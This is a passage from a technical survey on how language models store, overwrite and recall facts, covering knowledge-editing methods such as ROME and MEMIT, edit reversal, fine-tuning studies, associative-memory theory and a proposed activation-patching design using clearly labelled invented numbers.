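The mask changes MLP weights, so it doesn't test attention directly. What a head adds depends on how strongly it attends to "Tower" and on the content of the vector there. If a head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.2 and the Rome content there has a strength of 1, the head passes on 0.2. If an edit raises the strength to 10, the head passes on 2 without attending to "Tower" any more than before. Holmov and colleagues measured how much attention adds to the answer, which would fall after any change that removes Rome from the vector at "Tower".

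The results of Wang and colleagues also count against the claim. When they restrained the excess attention weights, edits still worked almost every time. This isn't conclusive, because their penalty applies only to heads above a threshold and may leave some excess attention in place. But it makes the simpler account more plausible, in which ordinary attention carries an unusually strong signal.

The fall from 98% to 38% may also have another explanation. ROME calculates its update assuming that every entry of the matrix is available. If a mask then sets a tenth of the entries to zero, the matrix no longer produces exactly the intended value, and some edits might fail whichever entries the mask removes. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to this.

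The later MLPs don't clearly show that the old fact survives either. They contributed about as much to old answers in the original model as to new answers in the edited one. That could mean that they still process the old answer, Paris, or that they strengthen whatever suitable answer reaches them.

The evidence that edits share a common structure is better. A mask that works on unseen facts and relations must rely on something many edits share, even if attention plays no special role in it.

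### Undoing an addition

ROME and MEMIT add an update to the old weights, so the edited matrix is $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$. Anyone who knows the update can subtract it to recover the old matrix and the old answer. This works for every such edit, so it isn't evidence that the edited model still contained the old fact. ROME calculates the update from the difference between the new value and the layer's old output, so subtracting the update restores the old output even if the edited model retained none of it.

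The small example used earlier to explain ROME shows how misleading this can be. Its edited matrix was

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the first entry of the output promoted Paris. The top row contains only zeros, so this layer can't promote Paris for any key at all. Subtracting the update still restores the original matrix, and the layer again outputs Paris for the Eiffel Tower.

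Some reversal experiments come close to this kind of subtraction. Holmov and colleagues found that they could reverse over 90% of edits by removing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most. Finding those weights requires comparing the edited model with the original.

The trained mask is better evidence because it restores no old values and mostly removes weights that the edit hardly changed. In GPT-2 XL, the edit changed the masked weights on average a tenth as much as weights overall. However, the mask's training used old answers, and the test facts came from the same ten relations, so a mask could score well partly by favouring common answers such as "French". The results on new relations suggest this isn't the main explanation, but the lower figure for Llama means it may still contribute.

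Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used only the edited model and did no training. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. They expected a ROME update to be strong enough to dominate the largest of these components. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several components.

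They then removed up to fifteen of the largest components and checked whether the model's next token was the same as before the edit. At the best setting for each model, it was the same for 94% of 310 edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in both GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. At the best setting for GPT-J, the model still gave the new answer for only 2% of edits, so it gave neither answer for about 18%. These cases aren't good evidence that the edit erased the old fact, since removing large components also damages the original part of the matrix.

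This method would fail in the two-entry example because the edited matrix there is itself a single rank-one component, and removing it leaves nothing. When the method works in a real model, the old answer must have come from what remained. It could still be in the edited matrix, because a ROME update's output depends on only one of the thousands of directions in a key. It could also come from layers that the edit never touched. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it gives little information about where the surviving fact is.

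Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits while keeping others by shrinking individual entries within the largest components. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, predictions for the edits they wanted to keep stayed the same in 74% of cases, compared with 21% when they removed the components entirely. Edits are therefore separate enough to undo some and leave most of the others in place, though they may share a structure, as Holmov and colleagues argue.

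### Recovery with the weights unchanged

The objection about subtraction applies less easily to methods that leave the edited weights unchanged. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short prefix of input vectors, placed before the prompt, to bring back old answers. They used one prefix for all the facts tested with a given model and editing method. Across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with five editing methods, these prefixes restored the model's pre-edit top prediction for 80% of held-out facts on average. Prefixes trained on one method's edits also worked on other methods' edits, with average recovery rates between 74% and 83%. A version of the prefix made of ordinary text restored 49%.

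The prefix doesn't depend much on the original model's predictions. Part of its training pushed the edited model's predictions towards those of the original, but removing this part changed the recovery rate for MEMIT edits only from 79% to 80% in GPT-2 XL, from 80% to 76% in GPT-J, and from 84% to 83% in Llama. Training still required the old answers to 1,000 other facts, so the prefix may contain information about which answers are common. But sixteen fixed vectors can't hold the separate answers to a thousand unseen questions, so most of that information has to come from the edited model.

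The prefix also reduced the MEMIT update's contribution at the edited layers, $\lVert \Delta k \rVert$, by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama. Attention carries information from the prefix to "Tower", where it changes the key, and the update responds less to the changed key. If $\Delta k$ were zero, the edited layer would produce exactly what the old weights produce for that key. The prefix therefore partly cancels the edit, although it was supposed to avoid cancellation. This isn't enough on its own to bring back the old answer, since the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover.

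The same process could explain why the new answer was weaker in layers 5 to 15 in Xie and colleagues' experiments. A question or a Wikipedia summary before the subject may move the subject's key away from the average key that ROME used, so that the edit adds less. Xie and colleagues did not measure the keys, so this explanation is only plausible.

Even with this complication, the prefix result supports the view that the edit suppresses the old fact, because the model can still give the old answer with the edited weights unchanged. But the result doesn't show that the model retrieves Paris on an ordinary prompt and then outputs Rome because its signal is stronger. The prefix may weaken the edit and so cause the model to retrieve Paris when it otherwise wouldn't.

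There is also some doubt about what the 80% means, because the prefix changes unedited models too. It raised their average rate of correct answers from 36% to 55%, as judged by another language model. In unedited Llama, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of answers that begin with the correct name from 29% to 72%, so it must often have changed the first word. Yet in edited models it restored the original first prediction for 84% of facts. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two tests used different facts.

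Evidence for suppression also comes from another method. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) also recovered pre-edit answers without changing the weights, using the original model, or doing any training.

A different kind of evidence comes from questions that require two facts. Asked "In which city is the tallest tower on the Champ de Mars?", a model might first identify the Eiffel Tower and then recall its location. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that models retrieve the second fact in such a chain at the last token, using deeper MLPs than they use for a direct question. Edits to shallow MLPs leave those deeper MLPs unchanged. As expected, PMET edits worked much better when the edited fact came first in the chain than when it came later.

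This suggests that a model can store one fact in two places and that an edit may change only one of them. But a model that fails to answer "Rome" may not have answered "Paris" either. Even "Paris" could come from what the model has stored about the Champ de Mars rather than from the old fact.

### Layers of the old and new answers

The studies assign the two answers to different depths, and sometimes to different components:

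| Study | Model | Where the new answer acts | Where the old answer acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 32 layers | Last subject token, layers 5 to 15 (relative depth 0.16 to 0.47) | Attention heads in layers 23 to 31 (0.72 to 0.97) |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 layers | MLP of layer 5 (0.18), then attention in middle and upper layers | Not traced |
| Holmov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Attention in layers 17 to 22 after a MEMIT edit (0.61 to 0.79) | MLPs after the edited layer |
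| Holmov and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Attention in layers 25 to 35 after a MEMIT edit (0.52 to 0.73) | MLPs after the edited layer |
| Baser and colleagues, trained prefix | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 32 layers | Edited MLPs in layers 4 to 8 (0.13 to 0.25) | Later layers, when the prefix is present |
| *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* | Not specific to one model | Shallow MLPs at the subject | Deeper MLPs at the last token |

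Xie and colleagues found that attention in late layers brought in the old answer, while Holmov and colleagues found that it brought in the new one. The prompts probably explain the difference. Xie and colleagues put the old answer in the text, so attention could copy it from there or use it to retrieve the old fact. Holmov and colleagues used ordinary prompts, in which the strongest signal came from the edited subject. The same heads could carry either answer, depending on which is available, so it would be a mistake to say that these layers store the old fact.

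The depths only partly fit the middle-layer claim. These edits mostly enter the model before the middle third, and then attention in the middle and upper layers carries the new answer to the last token. No study in the table shows the new answer becoming stronger than the old one specifically in the middle third.

Baser and colleagues came closest to observing this directly, using the logit lens to follow the old answer through edited models. Without the prefix, its log-probability fell in the later layers, most clearly in GPT-J and Llama 3. With the prefix, it rose there, much as it does in an unedited model. The fall could reflect late suppression, but it could also occur because probabilities must add up to 1. Once "Rome" has 95% of the probability, "Paris" can have at most 5%, even if every layer has left the Paris content untouched. The logit of "Paris" would be more informative, since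 it can stay the same while the logit of "Rome" rises above it.

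## Where training puts new facts

Unlike a ROME or MEMIT edit, further training on documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes weights throughout the model, and many of those changes may have little to do with the new answer. Researchers then have to work out which changes make the model answer "Rome".

### Mixing two sets of weights in one run

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, compared models before and after training by processing a single prompt with a mixture of both sets of weights. They start with the pretrained model and swap in weights from a fine-tuned copy, which has had further training on a small set of new facts. The choice can differ for every token and every component:

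$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a component, such as the MLP of layer 12, and $t$ is a token position. The researcher sets $\gamma_c(t)$ to 1 to use the fine-tuned weights for that component at that position. With the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", one run might use fine-tuned weights for the name and pretrained weights for everything after it. The later tokens can still attend to what the fine-tuned weights computed at the name.

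Activation patching is poorly suited to this comparison because a patched vector carries the results of all earlier layers and replaces what the receiving model had computed at that point. Grafting leaves the receiving model's vector in place and changes how a component processes it, so it tests that component's own contribution.

The disadvantage is that a grafted component receives input from layers it wasn't trained with. Some grafted models gave most of their probability to common words such as "the", which the researchers attribute to the mixture of features. A failed graft is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

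### Two routes to a new co-star

The new facts were about films, in three datasets of 1,000 records each. Each record had ten short training texts, of which five were article summaries and five were either single sentences or questions with answers. The first dataset put real actors in invented films, and the second used invented actors as well. The third used real films and real actors but shuffled the casts, so Keanu Reeves might star in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep.

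Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers). They counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's top five predictions. In the first set of experiments, they swapped all the weights at the chosen tokens:

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights (Nief and colleagues) | Result |
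|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| First actor's name only | Enough in some cases |
| Last token only | Enough in some cases, with 53% correct in Gemma; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everything except the name and the last token | Close to zero in all four models |
| Everything except the last token | Close to zero in three models, much better in GPT-2 XL |

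If using the fine-tuned weights only at the name is enough to produce the co-star, those weights must add the co-star there, and the pretrained weights can then bring it to the last token. This enrichment route matches the three-step account of recall. If using the fine-tuned weights only at the last token is enough, the co-star must come from those weights, because the pretrained weights processed the name without any information about the new film. Nief and colleagues call this the recall route. It doesn't fit the standard account, in which the last token mainly collects what the model has already retrieved at the subject.

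The near-zero result for all other tokens shows that the models need at least one of the two routes. GPT-2 XL can partly do without fine-tuned weights at the last token. The researchers suspect that the tokens in between retrieve the co-star from the enriched name and pass it to the last token.

The two routes may overlap less after more ordinary training. Each route became weaker on its own when the researchers used a lower learning rate and mixed in unrelated text. Each was also weaker when they fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each article, though using both routes still came close to full performance. Each route could therefore be nearly sufficient partly because of heavy training on repetitive texts.

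### Late components in the recall route

Swapping all the weights at a token gives no information about depth. To find the components behind the recall route, Nief and colleagues needed two models that had both learned the task, only one of which had learned the tested fact. They used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't name A when asked about B. One model read each pair of actors in both orders. The other read each pair only in the order the test did not use.

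They then moved components from the first model to the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving only the MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers restored most of the performance. An output matrix converts what a layer's attention heads have collected into the vector they add to the residual stream. Leaving out these matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The parts of attention that determine which tokens the heads attend to made little difference if the model had already learned the task.

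One plausible reading is that attention brings the actor's identity to the last token, the output matrices write it in a form that late MLPs can use, and those MLPs then add the co-star. This puts the recall route well beyond the middle third of the network. But the evidence for its depth comes from two small models, because the route was weak in the other two.

### Real films with new casts

The experiment with shuffled casts is the most similar of these to moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The models had probably learned something about the real films during pretraining, and fine-tuning then taught them different casts for those films. The results were similar to those for invented films, which surprised the researchers. Overwriting a fact apparently needs no additional token positions, and the new answer can use the same two routes as a fact about a person the model has never encountered.

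This is only weak evidence against the idea that a model needs a special step to resolve conflicts. Keanu Reeves can have made films with both Laurence Fishburne and Meryl Streep, so the new fact doesn't contradict the old one the way a new city for the Eiffel Tower would. The main test prompt also leaves out the film's title, so an answer from the original cast isn't strictly wrong. The score only measures whether the new co-star is among the top five predictions, so an old co-star could still rank first. The experiment shows how the new answer reaches the output, but not what happens to the old one.

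### Facts that only some questions bring out

A model can also learn a fact but fail to give it when asked in another form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one copy of Pythia 410M on facts written in five forms, and another copy on the same facts written only as statements. They then trained both copies on the same set of invented capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could then complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had been trained on, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right.

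The researchers then took the last token's vector from the statement and inserted it into the run with the failing form. Doing this at layer 4 of 24 raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. A vector from a question about a different country worked almost as well, so the inserted vector was mostly not supplying the answer itself.

The state of the last token therefore controls whether the model gives a fact it has learned, but this doesn't show that the fact is stored there. The country's vector may contain the capital in both runs, with the model extracting it in only one. Or the late MLPs may recall the capital only when the last token has the right form. Either way, a model trained on "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" might answer "Rome" to that wording and "Paris" to another, because the training didn't carry over to the second wording.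 Jang and colleagues didn't test this, since their invented countries had no earlier capitals.

### What a single layer can store

The two routes raise the question of whether factual recall requires a particular kind of storage. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that it doesn't, at least in a transformer with one layer. Their starting point is an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors as a sum:

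$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

The vector $e_x$ represents an input $x$, and $u_{f(x)}$ represents its answer $f(x)$. Multiplying the matrix $W$ by $e_x$ gives the correct answer's vector plus some noise from the other pairs. If the vectors are random with $d$ entries each, and no two inputs share an answer, $W$ can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to its $d^2$ parameters.

In their recall task, a sequence contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to output the matching answer. There are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, so $SR$ facts. The proof assumes that every token has a fixed random vector of length 1, and that different relations never share an answer. Let $D$ be the largest number of answers that any relation has. With high probability over the random vectors, weights exist that answer every question correctly under either of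 these conditions:

| Where the facts are (Nichani and colleagues) | Size needed, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Attention value and output matrices, no MLP | $d \gtrsim \max(R, D)$ and $H d_h \gtrsim S + R$ |
| MLP, with attention only selecting the subject and relation | $md \gtrsim SR$, $H d_h \gtrsim S + R$ and $m \gtrsim$ the largest number of facts that share one answer |

$H$ is the number of heads, $d_h$ the size of each head, and $m$ the width of the MLP. The second result also assumes the MLP's nonlinear function is a polynomial of high enough degree. Attention has $4Hd_hd$ parameters and the MLP has $2md$, so the MLP can store the facts with a number of parameters roughly proportional to $SR$. The same holds for attention if there are at least as many subjects as relations and no relation has more possible answers than there are relations. A relation such as "located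 in" has thousands of answers, so in practice attention would need more parameters than this.

The attention version scores each possible answer by adding two sums. The value and output matrices turn "Eiffel Tower" into the sum of all its answers, such as Paris and 1889, and "located in" into the sum of all locations, such as Paris, Rome and London. Paris is in both sums and scores 2, while Rome, London and 1889 score 1 each. In the MLP version, attention only adds the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" and "located in", and the MLP maps the result to Paris. The two models give the same answers, but changing the tower's stored location to Rome means changing attention weights in the first and MLP weights in the second.

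Nichani and colleagues also trained small models on the task. The number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, attention parameters could replace MLP parameters and vice versa, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the subject and relation. A separate lower bound shows that no method can store such facts much more compactly.

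We therefore can't tell from correct answers alone whether attention or the MLPs store a fact. The theorems concern which weights can exist, and training may not produce those weights. The theorems also don't cover depth, because the model has only one layer.

### Facts in the subject's own vector

The proof keeps the token vectors fixed, but real models learn them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) showed that learned token vectors can be a third location for facts. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, a one-layer transformer can store all $NR$ facts using vectors of length $6R \log N + 1$ and an MLP whose width grows only with $R \log N$. This result assumes that the relations share one set of answers and that, within each relation, every subject has a different answer.

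The subject's vector contains all its answers, and the MLP selects the one for the given relation. The facts have moved from the MLP into the table of token vectors, but the total number of parameters is similar.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on 4,096 subjects and found this structure. In the most direct test, they froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts, and calculated subject vectors that would encode them. The MLP then produced many of the new answers without further training. Making such a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome means changing the tower's vector and leaving the MLP unchanged.

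A name with several tokens has no single entry in the table, so a large language model would have to build such a vector in its layers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the last subject token in five language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The probes best predicted the right answer's output vector roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the network. But Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's tokens usually need no more processing after the first quarter of the network. The attribute apparently keeps getting easier to read from the subject's tokens after the model no longer needs to process them, so the layer where the probe works best isn't the layer where the model retrieves the fact.

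This also complicates the enrichment route. When Nief and colleagues swapped the weights at an actor's name, they normally swapped the token vectors too. Their result shows that training changed something at the name, but not whether the change was in the token table, the layers, or both.

### Which weights learn the facts in practice

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained either the attention or the MLPs of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and froze the rest. They used 8,000 questions that the model could already answer and 8,000 that it could not, and set aside other known facts to measure forgetting.

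| Weights trained (Kaplan and colleagues) | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Known facts kept aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The MLPs learned nearly as many facts on their own as the whole model did, and attention learned almost none. So although attention can store facts in theory, ordinary fine-tuning seems to put them in the MLPs. Attention in a real model can still learn new facts, since Shi, Yang and colleagues wrote facts into Qwen3.5-2B through its attention weights alone. But they tested each fact right after adding it, which is much easier than learning 8,000 facts together.

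Theory also gives a reason training might not reach the best possible storage. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed three steps of gradient descent in a one-layer transformer with random token vectors. Training could reach nearly optimal storage with nearly the least data possible when sequences were short, but longer sequences required either more parameters or more examples, because the model also has to learn which token matters.

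Attention can, however, learn from few examples how to use facts that the MLPs already store. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer model has to infer a relation from two pairs, such as Einstein and Germany, and apply it to a third person. The MLP stores all the facts and stays frozen. The researchers proved that training a small part of attention is enough, and that the number of training examples this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. Eight were often enough in their experiments. The proof relies on token vectors that don't overlap and on training that supplies the relation as an intermediate answer.

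A small amount of fine-tuning might therefore change a model's answers by changing how attention retrieves stored facts, without changing the facts themselves. The attention-only result in Qwen fits this, because that model learned to answer questions in the required format without learning new facts.

### Changing roles during pretraining

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that a model forms the attention patterns it uses for recall before it learns the facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people. The model first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while before learning facts about individuals. During the pause, attention from the position where the model gives its answer shifted towards the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the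 attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the pause disappeared. A pretrained model already has such patterns, which may be why its unchanged weights can extract a co-star that fine-tuning has added at a name.

The components that help recall a fact can keep changing for a long time during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which heads and MLPs contributed to recalling 160 facts in 40 snapshots of OLMo 7B and in the finished model. The number of heads with some role rose from 113 to 423 of 1,024. Heads with a general role appeared first, followed by more specialised ones. Heads in layers 10 to 18 of 32, at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.56, changed roles less often than those in earlier and later layers.

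Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. Of all the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about 20% had it in both. But the model had read only 838 billion of its 2.7 trillion training tokens at that snapshot, so the heads still had most of training in which to change. The MLPs looked more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, which could hide changes among its neurons.

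Attention heads can change roles during training, which complicates comparisons of a model before and after it learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If a head no longer supplies "Paris", it may have changed roles for reasons unrelated to the new fact. Comparing the model with a copy trained for the same length of time on other text would show how much of the change is specific to that fact.

### Damage to older facts

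Learning new facts also lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on the known facts set aside for testing by about 15 percentage points. These facts were about other subjects, so the new facts didn't contradict them. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy barely fell.

Zucchet and colleagues observed the same kind of damage in their small model. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover, but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

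The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the MLPs, because attention patterns hardly changed and a small network with no attention showed the same behaviour. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Attention patterns show only which tokens the heads attend to, so the value and output matrices, which determine what the heads copy, could also have changed. The small network shows only that MLPs can produce such damage without attention.

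Kaplan and colleagues explain the damage by treating the whole network as one associative memory. A training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the logit of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors of the two answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the vectors for the new and old subjects, much like the overlap that determines the side effects of a ROME edit.

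In one experiment, researchers trained a model on facts about invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After the model had learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With random codes, it fell by at most 4 points at any scale. Names that mixed realistic and random parts caused intermediate damage, in the order predicted by their overlap with real cities. The number of new facts alone therefore doesn't explain the forgetting.

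Kaplan and colleagues note that training could damage the route to a fact but leave the fact in the weights, so the loss may not be permanent. They reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

When the new fact is about the same subject as the old one, the overlap is as large as it can be, and the equation suggests that training lowers the old answer only until the new one clearly wins. Suppose that Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, that their output vectors don't overlap, and that Paris starts with a logit of 4 and Rome with 1. While the model still prefers Paris, $\bar{u}$ consists mostly of the Paris vector, so each step subtracts Paris as well as adding Rome. The two logits move by equal amounts, and once they reach 0 and 5, Rome has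 over 99% of the probability and the training signal nearly disappears. In a real model, a late layer could subtract Paris while earlier layers still supply it. The equation treats the network as one matrix, so it can't distinguish this from a change to the earlier layers themselves.

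## Experiments that would show where a conflict is resolved

The evidence on overwriting comes from different models, facts and ways of introducing the new answer, so it is hard to disprove the claim that models resolve conflicts in their middle layers. A supporter can explain an effect in late layers as the output of an earlier decision, and an effect in early layers as preparation for a later one. A proper test needs one model, one set of facts, and predictions that the researchers write down in advance.

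### Four rival hypotheses

Take Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so its middle third runs from layer 11 to layer 21. Its weights hold Paris, and a sentence in the prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Most of the findings so far fit at least one of these accounts:

- Early replacement: Rome displaces Paris at the subject's tokens during enrichment, before layer 11, so the last token has only Rome to collect.
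- Middle selection: both answers are available, and the model selects one of them at the last token in layers 11 to 21.
- Late competition: both answers reach the last token, and the stronger one wins in layers 22 to 32.
- Distributed decision: many layers each shift the balance a little, and no third of the network accounts for most of the shift.

The middle-layer claim is the second of these accounts. A model could also handle conflicts differently depending on the fact, or on whether the conflict comes from a prompt or from further training, so each kind of conflict has to be judged separately.

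### Prompts that differ only in the outcome

Patching can reveal only what differs between two prompts, so the choice of prompts largely determines what an experiment can find. Zhang and Nanda saw this when GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with one of two names. When they changed only the repeated name, patching found at most one of the three heads known to copy the answer. When they changed both names at their first mention, nearly every version of the method found all three.

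To trace how the model chooses between its memory and the prompt, patching should use two prompts that both contradict the memory but lead to different answers. One possible pair is "The atlas says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in" and the same text with "novel" in place of "atlas". If only one prompt contained the contradiction, patching would mostly trace where the information about Rome enters the model's computation. The researcher keeps only facts for which the model follows the prompt after "atlas" (here, "Rome") and its memory after "novel" ("Paris"). A pilot run would have to show that enough facts qualify, and other cues might work better. The results would then apply only to conflicts where changing the cue changes the answer, which excludes facts that the model always answers from memory.

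Each answer should be a single token, and the model should reliably give the old answer when nothing contradicts it. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to check a hypothesis. It helps to explore on one half of the subjects and confirm on the other.

### Patching the subject and the last token

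The main experiment saves the vectors from the atlas run and inserts them into the novel run, one layer at a time, separately at the second mention of the Eiffel Tower and at the last token, "in". It then repeats everything in the opposite direction. With 32 layers, two positions and two directions, this takes 128 patched runs per fact, or 64,000 short runs for 500 facts, which is practical for a model of this size.

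Patching in both directions is necessary because a component can matter even when patching it in one direction has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such a case. Suppose that the model answers "Rome" only if the vector at "Tower" favours Rome and the last token also contains a signal to trust the prompt. Inserting either one alone into the novel run changes nothing, but removing either one from the atlas run brings back "Paris", which shows that both matter. This is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

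The result of each patch is the rescaled logit difference introduced earlier, or normalised effect. With $\Delta$ for the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", it is

$$e(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{unpatched}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, the source run supplies the vector, and the unpatched run is the receiving run before patching. In an invented example, the logit difference is −2 in the unpatched novel run, +3 in the atlas run and +1 after patching at layer 16. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.6.

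In this example the answer flips when the difference passes 0, which corresponds to an effect of 0.4. A patch that destroys the information about both cities also leaves a difference of about 0, so it also scores 0.4. In the opposite direction, from +3 towards −2, the same damage scores 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and recommend looking at the logits separately, which also shows whether a patch raised "Rome" or lowered "Paris".

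### Reading a curve over layers

The table shows invented effects for one fact in the novel run. The last column uses a vector from a different conflict, in which the prompt places a little-known bridge in Madrid and the model's answer follows the prompt without any mention of an atlas.

| Patch after layer (invented numbers) | Subject, from the atlas run | Last token, from the atlas run | Last token, from the bridge run |
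|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 26 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The last-token curve must start at 0, because both prompts end in the same word, and must end at 1. As with the dated questions, the useful information is where it rises, and 0.75 of the rise comes between layers 10 and 21. The subject's vectors have little effect at any layer, which is evidence against early replacement.

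This rise still doesn't prove that the model selects an answer in the middle layers, since the patched vector might carry only the information that the source was an atlas. The bridge run helps because its vector contains neither the atlas nor Rome. If that vector makes the model answer "Rome" at layer 16, it must carry something more general, such as a preference for the prompt. By the last layer, the same vector carries Madrid, and the effect returns to the 0.4 expected when neither Rome nor Paris has an advantage.

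The choice of measure can also change whether an event falls in the middle third of the layers. Heimersheim and Nanda traced the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, while its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference increased only modestly. The event is therefore in the middle third if measured by rank alone (relative depth 0.63), but later if measured by probability alone (0.71).

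Averaging across facts can also hide where each fact switches. Suppose that half the facts switch sharply at layer 8 and the other half at layer 24. The average switching layer is 16, although no fact switches there, and the average curve rises in two steps that could be mistaken for a decision spread across many layers. The researcher should therefore find the layer where each fact's curve passes 0.5 and report the distribution of these layers.

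### Testing whether the effects add up

Patching one place at a time can't show how the subject and the last token work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give a direct test for pairs of attention heads, and it extends naturally to groups of components. Let $u$ stand for the MLP outputs at the subject in layers 1 to 10, taken from the atlas run, and $v$ for the attention outputs at the last token in layers 11 to 21, also from the atlas run. A 0 means that the group keeps its outputs from the novel run. Four runs then give the contrast

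$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference. In $Y(u,0)$, the researcher has to hold the last token's attention outputs fixed, since they would otherwise respond to the change at the subject. Ordinary patching of the subject lets them respond, so it doesn't supply this value. Again with invented numbers:

| Case | Neither | Subject only | Last token only | Both | $T$ |
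|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | −2 | 0 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Either is enough | −2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −5 |
| Both are necessary | −2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +5 |

A contrast near 0 would be consistent with each group contributing independently to the total. A large positive contrast would mean that the last token's contribution depends on what happened at the subject, so it would make little sense to assign the decision to either group alone.

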